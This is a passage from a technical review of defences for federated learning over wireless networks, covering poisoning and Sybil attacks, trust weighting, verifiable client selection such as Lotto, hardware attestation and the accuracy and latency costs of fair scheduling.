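Their answer, also called Ditto, gives each client a personal model $v_k$ in addition to the shared model *w*. The client chooses its personal model to minimise

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_k-w\|^2$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on its own data and λ sets how strongly the shared model pulls on the personal one. At λ = 0 the client trains alone, and at a very large λ it simply uses the shared model. Training proceeds as usual, except that each chosen client also updates its personal model and keeps it on the device. A client with unusual data can then have a model that suits it without needing extra weight in the average, and it can move away from a poisoned shared model.

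Li and colleagues calculated the best λ for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number from *n* noisy examples:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2+\dfrac{K_a\,(\tau_a^2-\tau^2)}{K(K-1)}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, τ² is the variance of the true numbers across honest clients, and $\tau_a^2$ is the larger variance across the $K_a$ malicious ones. Clients should rely less on the shared model when they have more data, differ more from each other or face stronger attacks. Random attackers change the best λ surprisingly little. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, their variance would have to be about 1,000 times the honest clients' variance to halve it. Colluders who all pushed in one direction could do much more harm, because their errors would not cancel.

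Ditto doesn't need to identify malicious clients, but it leaves the shared model unprotected, and a device that joins after training has only that model to start from. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the shared model's accuracy was 31.4% when 20% of clients used model replacement. Ditto's personalized models reached 61.3%, about the same as training alone (62.0%), so honest clients gained no accuracy from cooperating.

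Li and colleagues also assumed that devices choosing λ could tell whether an attack was strong, and they left backdoor attacks to future work. He, Chen and Zhang (2024) later found in *FedAA* that Ditto collapsed when more than 20% of clients reversed the signs of their updates.

### Lowering a suspect's weight

A server can also use every client's update but give suspicious ones less weight. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for banks that train a lending model together. The attacker tries to make the model treat demographic groups unequally while keeping its accuracy normal, so that accuracy checks miss the attack. Fairness here concerns groups of customers, not the banks acting as clients.

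Each client reports a bias score $F_k$ between 0 and 1. It is the difference between two groups in how often the client's model correctly recognises positive cases. The server gives client *k* the weight

$$\omega_k=\frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_j(\eta-F_j)},\qquad \eta>1$$

and clips every update. More bias always means less weight, and since η is greater than 1, no client's weight reaches zero. Suppose that two of three clients score 0.22, the third scores 0.85, and η is 1.01. The third client then gets 9% of the weight instead of a third. An honest bank whose customers produced a score of 0.85 would also get 9%. The mistake would cost it almost three-quarters of its influence, but the model would still learn something from its customers.

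Trivedi and colleagues tested three clients, one of them malicious. On Taiwanese credit data, an attacker whose accuracy was within one percentage point of normal got 19.8% of the weight, compared with 33.3% under equal weighting. On an income dataset, the attacker got slightly more than a third of the weight at three of the four attack strengths, because the honest clients' own models were so biased that the attacker looked fairer than average. Like a distance test, the rule therefore fails when honest clients vary so much that an attacker does not stand out.

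The method also assumes that clients report their scores honestly, which Trivedi and colleagues call its most serious limitation. A malicious client on a phone network would have no reason to be honest.

### What a wrong accusation costs

*Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 121 papers and argues that many fairness methods protect the system more than the people who depend on it. An honest client that a defence mistakes for an attacker may lose its reputation, its place in later training and any payment for taking part, and may then stop cooperating. When the client is a hospital or a bank, much of the harm falls on its patients or customers. Taik and colleagues want designers to ask whether excluding an honest client does more harm than missing an attacker.

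Supporters of strict detection can reply that a poisoned model harms every client, including those with unusual data. In Kuznetsov and Wang's tests, plain averaging made little progress after the early rounds when half the clients mislabelled their images, and a model that has learned almost nothing is no use to clients with unusual data either.

How often a flagged client is really an attacker depends on how common attackers are. Suppose that a test catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 10% of honest clients. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, it flags nine attackers and nine honest clients. If only one is malicious, it still flags about ten honest clients, so more than nine out of ten accusations are false. Even in a run with no attackers, it flags a tenth of the honest clients. These are unlikely to be a random tenth, because a test for unusual updates picks out clients with unusual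 data.

He and colleagues measured the harm from excluding too many clients. Their server keeps a fixed percentage of clients, those whose models lie closest to all the others. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, average accuracy tended to rise and differences between clients tended to shrink as the server kept more clients, up to 80%. Both were best at exactly 80%, where average accuracy was 90.3%, and both got sharply worse beyond that.

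Excluding honest clients therefore made the model both less accurate and less equal. The best cut-off was the true share of honest clients, which a real server does not know. He and colleagues chose not to let the server adjust the cut-off automatically, because colluders could behave well until the server kept every client, then attack together.

### Clients that the server rarely hears from

On a wireless network, a client with a poor link sends few updates, so the server has little evidence to judge it by. Suppose a filter rejects 30% of the updates from an honest client with unusual data and 70% of those from an attacker, and the server excludes any client with more than half of its updates rejected. The server would wrongly exclude the honest client 16% of the time after five updates, but only about 2% of the time after 25.

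If the server chooses 20 of 100 clients at random, a client gets 25 turns in about 125 rounds. Under best-channel scheduling, a client 400 metres from the server takes part in under 1% of rounds and would need more than 2,500 rounds to get as many turns. A participation floor would help because it guarantees the server some evidence about every client. With a floor of 0.15, a client would get 25 turns in at most about 170 rounds.

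Some scoring methods also reward frequent participation directly. Kuznetsov and Wang warn that approximate Shapley scores can undervalue clients that join late or take part infrequently. Their method weights each client by the running total of its scores. If each useful turn added about the same amount, a client that the server chose five times as often would have about five times the weight in each round it joined, and so about 25 times the influence overall. Their server drew clients at random, so this did not arise in their experiments.

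Taik and colleagues note that servers often drop slow clients from a round, which leaves those clients under-represented. A trust rule could worsen this if it penalised them for absence or irregular updates. FLARE, for example, lowers the reputation of clients that respond irregularly.

The experiments described here do not measure how often a poor link leads to an honest client being wrongly excluded. Otmani and colleagues had every client take part in every round, as did Augello and colleagues in their main tests. Kuznetsov and Wang gave all clients the same chance of selection, and Trivedi and colleagues' poisoning tests had only three clients. Ads and colleagues simulated wireless links but drew the trust scores at random.

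### Measuring both errors together

To settle the question, researchers would have to report how many honest clients a defence excludes next to how often the attack succeeds, on the same non-identical data. Suppose that 100 clients train a model, ten of them are malicious, and only six honest clients hold a particular rare class. Three of those six are close to the server and three are at the edge of the cell. The researchers would run a trust rule at several levels of strictness, and also run a participation cap with clipping and no detection. For each run they would report:

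- the attack's success rate
- the share of honest clients that the server excluded, and the weight that the others lost
- the same two figures for the six clients with the rare class, separately for near and distant ones
- the model's accuracy on the rare class

They would repeat every run without attackers to measure any harm the defence itself does. The results would favour trust if some level of strictness stopped attacks that got past the cap while keeping the six clients in training. If every level strict enough to stop those attacks also shut out the distant clients that hold the rare class, a server that needs that class would do better to limit every client's influence equally and accept some risk of poisoning.

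## Fake identities and dishonest servers

An equal limit on each client's influence protects the model only if each client is a separate party and the server applies the limit. But one attacker may register many clients, and the server may choose clients to serve its own interests.

### How fake identities get around participation limits

A server identifies its clients only by something like an account or a cryptographic key. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many identities and takes part under all of them. A participation cap applies to each identity separately, so an attacker with *m* identities can take up to *m* times the share allowed to one identity.

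Suppose 100 honest clients compete for 20 places per round and no identity may take part in more than 30% of rounds. One malicious identity can hold at most 1.5% of the total weight, but 34 can fill just over half the places and 67 can fill them all. The attacker reaches these figures only if the scheduler favours its identities, for example because they report strong channels. Random selection limits them to their share of the population, which is 25% for 34 identities and 40% for 67.

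A fixed participation cap also becomes looser as identities join. With 100 clients and 20 places, a cap of 0.2 forces equal participation. If 43 fake identities join, the equal rate falls to 0.14, but a cap still set at 0.2 lets the fake identities take up to 43% of the weight instead of 30%. The server would have to lower the cap whenever the population grew. A participation floor of 0.15 would guarantee 33 fake identities about a quarter of the places, and a 34th would make the floor impossible to meet for everyone.

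Fake identities also weaken trust records, because an attacker can abandon an identity with a bad record and register a new one. Under MAB-RFL, a new identity has an average selection chance of 50%, compared with 8% for a client that the server has rejected ten times. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) mentions systems that limit how many new clients can join per round. These limits slow a mass arrival, but a patient attacker can register identities gradually before it attacks.

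### What fake clients cost and what they achieve

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared fake clients with compromised ones, which are real devices that an attacker has taken over together with their data. They assumed that an attacker can rent a hijacked device from a botnet for $1 and that 1% of such devices run the application whose model is being trained. An attacker must therefore rent 10,000 devices to get 100 compromised clients, but only 100 devices to run 100 fake ones.

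They also proposed a hybrid attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to a large number of fake clients. The fake clients use these images to work out harmful updates that will pass the server's aggregation rule. Fake clients without any data can only push the shared model towards a random, useless one.

The tests used FEMNIST with 3,400 real clients, and the server picked 25 clients at random in each of 1,000 rounds. The table shows how much accuracy each attack removed, in percentage points. Without an attack, accuracy was between 84% and 88%, depending on the aggregation rule.

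| Malicious share | Malicious clients | Cost | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 378 fake | $378 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 4 compromised, 374 fake | $400 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 340 compromised | $34,000 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 1,458 fake | $1,458 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 1.9 | 14.7 |
| 30% | 4 compromised, 1,452 fake | $1,456 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 16.5 |
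| 30% | 1,020 compromised | $102,000 | 32.0 | 47.2 | 39.6 | 29.9 |

When 30% of clients were malicious, the hybrid attack did 55–68% as much damage as the fully compromised attack and cost about 1.4% as much. Multi-Krum easily recognised fake clients that had no data, but not those with generated data. Clipping did little against either kind of fake client, because honest updates shrink as the model improves while malicious updates stay at the clipping limit.

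The real damage could be greater than the table shows, because Mozaffari and colleagues report the model's highest accuracy at any point in training and gave Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious updates in each round.

The prices are much less certain. One computer can emulate several phones, which would make fake clients cheaper still. But Mozaffari and colleagues think that large applications such as Gboard already keep out fake clients created in bulk. A wireless cell adds an obstacle that they did not consider, because a client has to be within range of the base station and hijacked devices are scattered around the world. However, an attacker needs few fake clients in a small cell. With 100 honest clients, 43 fake identities make up 30% of the population.

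### Why similar updates are weak evidence of a common owner

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) proposed an early defence that tried to recognise fake identities by their behaviour. In one experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a different handwritten digit, and malicious clients labelled 1s as 7s. One malicious client caused the model to misclassify 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96%. Two were enough because only one honest client held any 1s. An attacker who targets a rare class may therefore need far fewer identities than half the number of clients.

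Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that identities with one owner pursue the same goal, so their updates point in more similar directions over time than those of honest clients with different data. The server works as follows:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between every pair of totals.
3. It reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a fake one.
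4. It lowers the weight of clients that are too similar to another client, and rescales the weights so that the highest is 1.

FoolsGold works without an honest majority or an estimate of the number of attackers, but it has to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. A cell of 100 clients has 4,950 pairs, which is easy to handle, but 3,400 clients have 5.8 million.

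FoolsGold's main weakness is that the attacker decides what each fake identity sends. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested FoolsGold with simulated hospitals. It stopped fake hospitals that sent similar updates but failed once the attacker altered each update slightly.

Attackers can also use generated data to make fake identities look different from one another. Mozaffari and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with five compromised and 106 fake clients attacking a model protected by Multi-Krum. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points when the fake clients reused the compromised clients' images and by 47.8 points when they used generated ones. Mozaffari and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the reused images, which made the updates nearly identical. They did not test FoolsGold, but generated images would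 give each identity its own data, and FoolsGold relies on honest clients having distinct data.

Honest clients can also resemble each other. Two traffic cameras on the same street may send similar updates, and FoolsGold could reduce the weight of both. A base station might detect fake identities better by comparing how their signals fade, because identities that transmit from one antenna share a channel and fade together. None of these studies tested this, and an attacker with several antennas could avoid detection.

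### Tying an identity to a device

A server can instead make each identity costly to obtain. Mobile networks already do this to some extent, because a phone proves its identity with a secret key on its SIM card and the operator issues one key per subscription. If the server accepted one client per subscription, an attacker would have to pay for each identity. However, one customer can hold several subscriptions, the operator would have to confirm each one to the server, and many sensors connect without a SIM.

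Tertulino and colleagues used a stricter check, in which a licensing body signs a credential for each hospital and the server uses only updates from hospitals that hold one. With this check, the model performed as well as it did without an attack when up to 60% of participants were fake. Without it, every robust aggregation rule they tried failed when half the participants were fake hospitals that trained on real records with flipped labels. The check could not stop a genuine hospital that flipped its own labels, but adding a median handled both attacks. Most phones and sensors have no equivalent of the licences that hospitals already hold.

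Hardware attestation ties an identity to a chip. The manufacturer puts a signing key in a protected part of the processor, and the device uses the key to sign statements about the software it runs. If the server accepts one identity per chip, an attacker can no longer use emulated phones as fake clients.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends attestation to the training itself. In its system, Sentinel, a recorder in the protected part of the processor logs which steps the training program runs and how it uses the data, gradients and settings. The device signs the log together with its update and a fresh number from the server, so it cannot reuse an old report. The server rejects the update if the log departs from normal training.

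In simulations with 100 clients, Sentinel reduced the success rate of every backdoor tested to zero. On non-identical CIFAR-10 data, the same attacks succeeded about 27% of the time against FLTrust and 99.9% of the time against Krum. All of these attacks tampered with the running program, which is what Sentinel detects. A device that trained correctly on false images would probably pass. Sentinel also does not protect against physical attacks, and a malicious owner has physical access to the device. Attestation therefore mainly forces an attacker to poison data, which Mozaffari and colleagues consider a weaker attack than sending arbitrary updates.

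On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, Sentinel made training 9–20% slower and used less than 1% more memory. The server checked each report in under seven milliseconds. Sending the log might be a bigger burden on a slow radio link. With the larger image model, the log reached 119 kilobytes for 256 images and grew roughly in proportion to the number of images. At that rate, five passes over 500 images would add more than a megabyte to each upload.

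Many sensors are much less powerful than a Raspberry Pi, and some have no protected area. A server that required attestation would have to train without their data.

### How Lotto lets clients check the selection

Even if every identity is genuine, the server still decides who takes part. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a server that tries to read clients' private data. Secure aggregation normally prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each client's protection depends on secrets that it shares among the other participants, so a server that fills the round with enough accomplices can uncover an honest client's update.

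Their system, also called Lotto, lets clients verify that selection was close to random. A trusted registration service first gives every client a pair of keys, one secret and one public. To fill *s* places from a population of *n*, each round then works as follows:

1. The server announces the round number and *n*. Clients refuse to continue if *n* is below an agreed minimum or if the server has used the round number before.
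2. Each client feeds the round number and its secret key into a verifiable random function. The result is an unpredictable number and a proof that others can check with the client's public key.
3. A client volunteers if its number is below a threshold, which is set so that about 1.3*s* clients volunteer.
4. The server picks *s* volunteers at random and sends each of them the full list with the proofs.
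5. Each participant checks the proofs and signs the list. The server passes on the signatures, and participants quit if they received different lists.

A client's key and the round number allow only one valid result, so the client cannot try again for a better number. The server cannot predict the results, so it cannot work out in advance which clients to hack. It can still cheat in step 4 by dropping honest volunteers, but with 30% more volunteers than places, this raises the expected dishonest share by a factor of at most about 1.3.

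If *c* clients are dishonest, *x* of them end up in the round, and each volunteers with probability *q*, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\!\left[\frac{x}{s}>\eta\,\frac{c}{n}\right]\le\Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}(c,q)>\eta\,\frac{cs}{n}\right],\qquad q=\frac{1.3\,s}{n_{\min}}$$

where η is the factor by which the dishonest share exceeds its share of the population, $n_{\min}$ is the agreed minimum population, and Bin(*c*, *q*) is the number of dishonest volunteers. With 200,000 clients, 1,000 of them dishonest, and 200 places, the chance that dishonest clients take more than 5% of the places is about one in eight million.

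The guarantee is weaker in a small cell. With 100 clients, ten dishonest, and 20 places, the bound on the chance that dishonest clients fill half the places is about one in 700,000, compared with one in 94 million under an honest draw. With 20 dishonest clients, the bound rises to 1.8%, compared with 0.06% under an honest draw. Jiang and colleagues think selection is unnecessary with so few clients because all of them can take part, but a wireless server may not have enough bandwidth for that.

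### Random selection from a refined pool

Many servers want to choose fast clients with useful data, but other clients cannot check the measurements of speed and usefulness. In Lotto, the server therefore uses these measurements only to exclude a fixed fraction *d* of clients with the worst scores, and then runs the random procedure on the rest.

In the worst case, a dishonest server excludes only honest clients. Excluding a fraction *d* of all clients this way raises the dishonest share of the pool by a factor of 1/(1 − *d*). If 5% of clients are dishonest and the server excludes 75%, the dishonest share rises to 20%. Excluding 20% would raise a 10% share to only 12.5%.

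The same limit applies to clients that lie to an honest server. Under best-channel scheduling with 100 clients and 20 places, a forged channel report can increase a client's participation fivefold. With a refined pool that excludes 20% of clients, a lie can at most keep the client in the pool, where its chance of selection is 1.25 times what it would be without the exclusion. This limit may be the part of Lotto that is most useful against poisoning.

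Jiang and colleagues compared Lotto with random selection and with Oort, which ranks clients by speed and data quality. They used 700 clients, with 70 per round, and excluded any client in the worst 20% for speed or data quality. The table shows how many times faster Lotto reached a target performance.

| Task | Compared with random selection | Compared with Oort |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 2.1 | 1.1 |
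| Photographs (OpenImage) | 3.0 | about the same |
| Next-word prediction (Reddit) | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Excluding clients for either low speed or poor data quality removes about 36% of them if the two are unrelated. A dishonest server could then raise the adversarial clients' share from 10% to about 16%, so the gain in speed weakens security somewhat.

In this test, only a few clients responded very slowly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when most clients are poor. That may be common in a wireless cell, because if clients are spread evenly within 500 metres of the base station, half of them are more than 350 metres away. The method would also exclude mainly distant clients, who may hold rare data.

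### Selection recorded on a blockchain

*Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest server can learn about a client's data even without accomplices. The server runs one round with the victim and another with the same clients but without the victim. The difference between the two sums of client models approximates the victim's model. In a test, an attack using this approximation correctly determined whether an image was in the victim's training data 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

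Their defence also uses verifiable random functions, but it takes the random input for each round from recent blocks on a public blockchain. The server records the list of selected clients there. A client that qualified but is missing from the list can submit its proof directly to the blockchain and force its inclusion. Lotto instead limits how much a server gains by dropping clients.

The work also describes an attack on simpler schemes that choose clients by a fixed function of their public keys and the round number. Dishonest clients can register last and try many keys until they find some that the function will select often. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by using randomness that nobody knows at registration, while Lotto has the registration service create the keys.

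With a million clients, the protocol took each client about 0.03 seconds of computing per round. Nguyen and colleagues did not report how long each round waits for the blockchain to confirm the lists, and in a wireless system that delay could matter more than the computing time. To appeal, a client also needs a route to the blockchain that the dishonest server does not control. A phone may not have one if the server's operator also runs the base station.

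### Why trusted hardware is not enough

A server could also run the selection code in protected hardware so that its operator cannot alter it. According to *DIST-FL*, the operator can still bias the selection by blocking messages to and from the protected program, or by restoring the program to an earlier saved state and repeating a random draw until the operator likes the result. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each round selects 20, an operator would need about 1,500 draws on average to get a round in which at least half of the selected clients are malicious.

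The proposed defence replaces the single server with at least 2*f* + 1 servers, of which up to *f* may be dishonest. The servers keep a shared log that none of them can rewind, and the server leading a round must receive messages from at least *f* + 1 of them before it combines the updates. When the attacker tried to exclude all clients with pictures of trucks, accuracy on trucks was 12.5% with a single protected server and 84.0% with the group. Training with the group took about twice as long to converge, roughly 2,350 seconds instead of 1,210.

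In a single cell, every message passes through the same base station. A dishonest operator of that station can block a client's messages to all the servers at once. *DIST-FL* assumes that messages between honest parties arrive within a limited time, so its guarantee does not cover this case.

### Which guarantees help against poisoning

Lotto and the blockchain protocol protect privacy, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the server does not try to damage the model. A malicious server could change the model after combining the updates, and no proof about selection would prevent that. Verifiable selection helps against poisoning only if someone else checks the aggregation, or if one party schedules the clients and another, honest party combines their updates.

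The limit on the dishonest share carries over in those cases because it does not depend on the dishonest clients' goals. It keeps their share of the selected clients close to their share of the population, so robust aggregation is less likely to face a round with a malicious majority. It cannot correct a population already full of fake identities. Jiang and colleagues rely on registration to keep those out, arguing that registering millions of identities would be too expensive.

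Robust aggregation and clipping, the other half of the defence, need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. To defend against poisoning, a server would have to use Lotto's selection without secure aggregation, or have clients prove cryptographically that their hidden updates are within the clipping limit.

### What an identity costs on a real network

Jiang and colleagues consider fake identities prohibitively expensive, while Mozaffari and colleagues put the cost at $1 each. Population size explains part of the difference. To make up 30% of all identities, an attacker needs about 43 fakes among 100 honest clients but almost 430,000 among a million. These would cost about $43 and $430,000 at $1 each, or $4,300 and $43 million if each identity required a $100 phone.

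Neither group measured the price on a cellular network. Researchers could do so with an operator's help by setting up a training task in one cell and paying a team to enrol as many fake clients as possible. They would repeat the test with no identity check, with one client per subscription, and with hardware attestation. For each check they would record:

- the cost of each accepted identity, including subscriptions, devices and labour
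- how many identities one radio could operate at once
- how many identities lasted until the end of training
- how many honest devices the check turned away

Participation limits and random draws would offer little protection in a small cell if the team could cheaply enrol 43 identities under every check that honest devices could pass. If each identity required a separate phone and subscription, those limits would work roughly as calculated, and hijacked honest devices would be the larger threat.

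## What the defences cost in accuracy and latency

Total training time is the number of rounds multiplied by the average length of a round, so a scheduler can shorten rounds but need more of them, or the reverse. Final accuracy is a separate concern, because some schedulers never produce a good model however long they run. Most available figures come from simulations in which every client is honest, so they measure how much accuracy and time a defence loses when nobody attacks.

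### What fair scheduling cost in one simulated cell

Ozfatura and colleagues tested their schedulers with 100 clients placed at random within 500 metres of the server. Each client held 500 CIFAR-10 images from at most four of the ten classes. The server collected 20 updates per round, one upload at a time, for 5,000 rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs. The settings are the share of places reserved for the fastest clients, the age threshold and the participation cap. The last column is the length of a round multiplied by 5,000.

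| Scheduler | Settings | Final accuracy (%) | Seconds per round | Days in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest first | none | diverged | not given | not given |
| Age-aware | 90% | 80.7 | 315 | 18.2 |
| Age-aware | 70% | 82.0 | 415 | 24.0 |
| Opportunistic | 50%, age 5, cap 0.4 | 84.0 | 70 | 4.1 |
| Opportunistic | 50%, age 5, cap 0.3 | 83.8 | 87 | 5.0 |
| Opportunistic | 25%, age 5, cap 0.4 | 83.7 | 138 | 8.0 |
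| Opportunistic | 25%, age 5, cap 0.3 | 84.1 | 141 | 8.2 |
| Opportunistic | 50%, age 10, cap 0.4 | 83.2 | 86 | 5.0 |
| Opportunistic | 50%, age 10, cap 0.3 | 83.7 | 84 | 4.9 |
| Opportunistic | 25%, age 10, cap 0.4 | 83.4 | 87 | 5.0 |
| Opportunistic | 25%, age 10, cap 0.3 | 83.9 | 85 | 4.9 |
| Random | none | 83.9 | "very high" | not given |

Fastest-first scheduling learned quickest at the start, but it kept using data from the same nearby clients, so it settled on a poorer model and finally diverged. Age-aware scheduling was slower and less accurate than the opportunistic rule. At its best setting, the opportunistic rule came within 0.1 points of the accuracy of random selection, a difference well within the variation between runs. That setting was the fastest of eight, and the others took 84 to 141 seconds per round. These times depend on model size and bandwidth, so the ratios between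 schedulers matter more than the absolute values.

The opportunistic rows also show roughly how a participation cap affects accuracy and latency. Four pairs of rows differ only in the cap. In three of them, tightening it from 0.4 to 0.3 changed the length of a round by less than 3% and raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.5 points. In the fourth, it lengthened the round by 25% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The tighter cap limits ten colluding clients to 15% of the total weight instead of 20%, and in most of these pairs that protection did little harm to accuracy or latency. Ozfatura and colleagues did not test a cap of 0.2, which would force equal participation.

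### Why the opportunistic rule escapes most of the trade-off

Random selection is slow in this simulation mainly because it often picks clients when their signal is weak. If clients are spread evenly over the cell, about 84% are more than 200 metres from the server, where the upload rate is almost proportional to signal strength. The signal fluctuates from round to round and, under the fading model used here, falls below a tenth of its average about 10% of the time. The upload then takes more than ten times as long as usual. With 20 randomly chosen clients, about 86% of rounds include at least one with a signal this weak.

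Let *x* be a client's current signal divided by its average. The upload time is proportional to 1/*x*. If the server only accepts clients with *x* above a threshold θ, the average upload time, measured against the time at average signal strength, is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac1x\;\Big|\;x>\theta\right]=e^{\theta}\int_{\theta}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-x}}{x}\,dx$$

This average is 0.60 for θ = 1, the threshold that Ozfatura and colleagues used for the opportunistic places. It grows without limit as θ approaches zero, which is why waiting for every randomly chosen client takes so long. The opportunistic rule lets the model learn from distant clients' data, but waits until those clients can upload quickly. The age-aware rule multiplies a client's upload rate by its age, so a client that has waited long enough gets a place even during a fade.

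The simulation probably overstates this gain because it keeps every channel constant for a whole round, which lasts more than a minute. A moving phone's signal changes much faster, so many fades would average out within one upload. Random selection would then be faster than in the simulation, and waiting for a good channel would save less time. A fixed sensor's signal hardly changes, so the server would gain almost nothing by waiting for it to improve.

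The timing also depends on channel reports, which a client can forge to choose its round. A safer version would exclude only clients in a deep fade and draw at random from the rest. With θ = 0.25, the server would exclude about 22% of clients in each round, no upload would take more than four times as long as usual, and the average upload would take 1.34 times as long. A client that always claimed a good signal would take part in about 26% of rounds instead of 20%. This version is slower than the opportunistic rule, but a client would gain very little by lying. None of the schedulers described here works this way.

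### What larger rounds cost

When clients upload in turn, doubling the number of clients in a round roughly doubles the upload time. The table shows upload time alongside the risk that most clients in a round are malicious, when ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects clients at random.

| Clients per round | Upload time compared with ten clients | Chance of at least one malicious majority round in 1,000 |
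|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 49% |
| 11 | 1.1 | 6.5% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.13% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.001% |

The first few extra clients provide most of the safety. Going from 15 to 20 clients per round takes a third more upload time to remove a risk that is already small. With 20 malicious clients, the server would need to select about 30 clients per round to bring the risk below 1%, which takes three times the upload time of a round of ten.

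Choosing more clients per round may not speed up learning enough to make up for the extra uploads. In McMahan and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, choosing twenty clients per round instead of ten only reduced the number of rounds needed to reach the same accuracy from 206 to 200. If the clients had uploaded one at a time, the server would have had to wait for 4,000 uploads instead of 2,060.

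Doubling the time is not inevitable, however. If clients share the band and upload side by side, a client with bandwidth *B* gets the rate

$$r=B\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P\,h}{B\,N_0}\right)$$

where *P* is its transmit power, *h* the channel gain and $N_0$ the noise per unit of bandwidth. A narrower channel lets in less noise, so a client with a weak signal loses very little by using one. With Ozfatura and colleagues' figures for power, path loss and noise, a client 400 metres away keeps about 95% of its upload rate when it uses only a twentieth of the band. Twenty such clients could therefore upload side by side in about the time that one needs alone, and 40 would take only about 5% longer than 20. Clients near the server lose more, but their uploads are short anyway. The server would still need a deadline or a fading threshold, because a larger random round is more likely to include a client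 in a very deep fade.

*Toward Understanding Federated Learning over Unreliable Networks* (Feng, Arafa and colleagues, 2024) simulates 100 clients, each with probability *p* of having a usable link in a given round. At *p* = 0.8, training needed fewer rounds when the server had more channels, and also when it chose the clients with the highest age rather than at random. At *p* = 0.1, neither change helped, because only about ten clients had a usable link in each round and the server took almost all of them.

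Feng and colleagues saved rounds by adding momentum at the server, so that each step of the model also continues in the direction of the previous one. With momentum, training converged faster on ten channels than on thirty without it. This saves radio time, but it doesn't make a round of ten clients any less likely to contain a malicious majority.

When few clients are within reach, the server can skip small rounds or buffer their updates. In the case Maric and Abbas simulated, where each of 200 clients takes part 3% of the time, skipping every round with fewer than eight updates allows about one model step every four rounds and discards about 60% of uploads. Buffering discards no uploads and allows a step every 1.8 rounds on average.

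However, buffered updates are out of date when the server uses them. *SEAFL* (Islam, Panta and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight of late updates to reduce this problem, and reached a target accuracy in up to about 22% less time than the closest competing method. This figure is for stale updates from slow clients in general, so it gives only a rough idea of how much time careful weighting could save here.

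### Schedulers from 2025 and 2026

Recent wireless schedulers try to get more accuracy out of each upload. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedCGD*, choose clients whose data complement each other. Suppose two classes are equally common overall. Two clients with an 80/20 and a 20/80 mixture make a better pair than two clients that both have 51/49, although each looks worse alone. FedCGD looks for the group that minimises

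$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N b}}+\sum_c G_c\,\big|\bar p_c-p_c\big|$$

where *N* is the number of clients in the group, *b* the number of examples each uses per step, and σ the random variation between examples. In the second term, $\bar p_c$ is the share of class *c* in the group's data, $p_c$ its share in everyone's data, and $G_c$ the weight of that class. The first term favours more clients and the second favours a balanced group.

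Chen and colleagues simulated 64 clients, each available 30% of the time, within 250 metres of a base station with 20 MHz of bandwidth and a two-second upload deadline. FedCGD scheduled about ten clients per round, while best-channel scheduling managed almost 18. Every method reached about the same final accuracy when all classes were equally common, but FedCGD's was 4.3 points higher than the best rival's when half the classes were nine times as common as the others.

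Because the deadline fixed the time per round, choosing fewer clients saved bandwidth but did not shorten rounds. It also made rounds less safe. If six of the 64 clients were malicious, they could never make up half of a round of 17, but they would make up at least half of a random round of ten about once in 5,400 rounds. Clients also tell the server which classes they hold, so an attacker could falsely claim rare ones to be chosen more often. Every available client trains before the server decides which ones upload, so nearly half of the training goes unused.

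*Robust Federated Learning in Unreliable Wireless Networks* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses failed uploads. Its scheduler, FedCote, raises the selection probability of clients with poor links so that the updates that arrive represent all classes in the right proportions. The simulation had 20 clients and ten places per round. Twelve clients had perfect links, four failed to upload in 50% or 80% of rounds, and four always failed. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

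| Selection rule | Identical data | Two classes per client |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.5 | 68.6 |
| Highest loss (Power-of-Choice) | 84.3 | 71.6 |
| FedCote | 84.6 | 75.2 |
| Random, with no failed uploads | 86.2 | 77.0 |

Results on the non-identical data varied by about two to five points between runs, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact gaps between them. Wang and colleagues did not measure time, but the number of lost uploads follows from their set-up. Two of the ten classes reached the server only through two clients that failed 80% of the time. To balance the classes, FedCote has to give these two clients about half of all places. About five of ten uploads then arrive, compared with 6.7 under random selection.

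An attacker could also exploit this by dropping most of its uploads on purpose, waiting for the server to compensate, and then delivering every upload. If one of those two clients did this, its updates would make up roughly a third of the average in each round.

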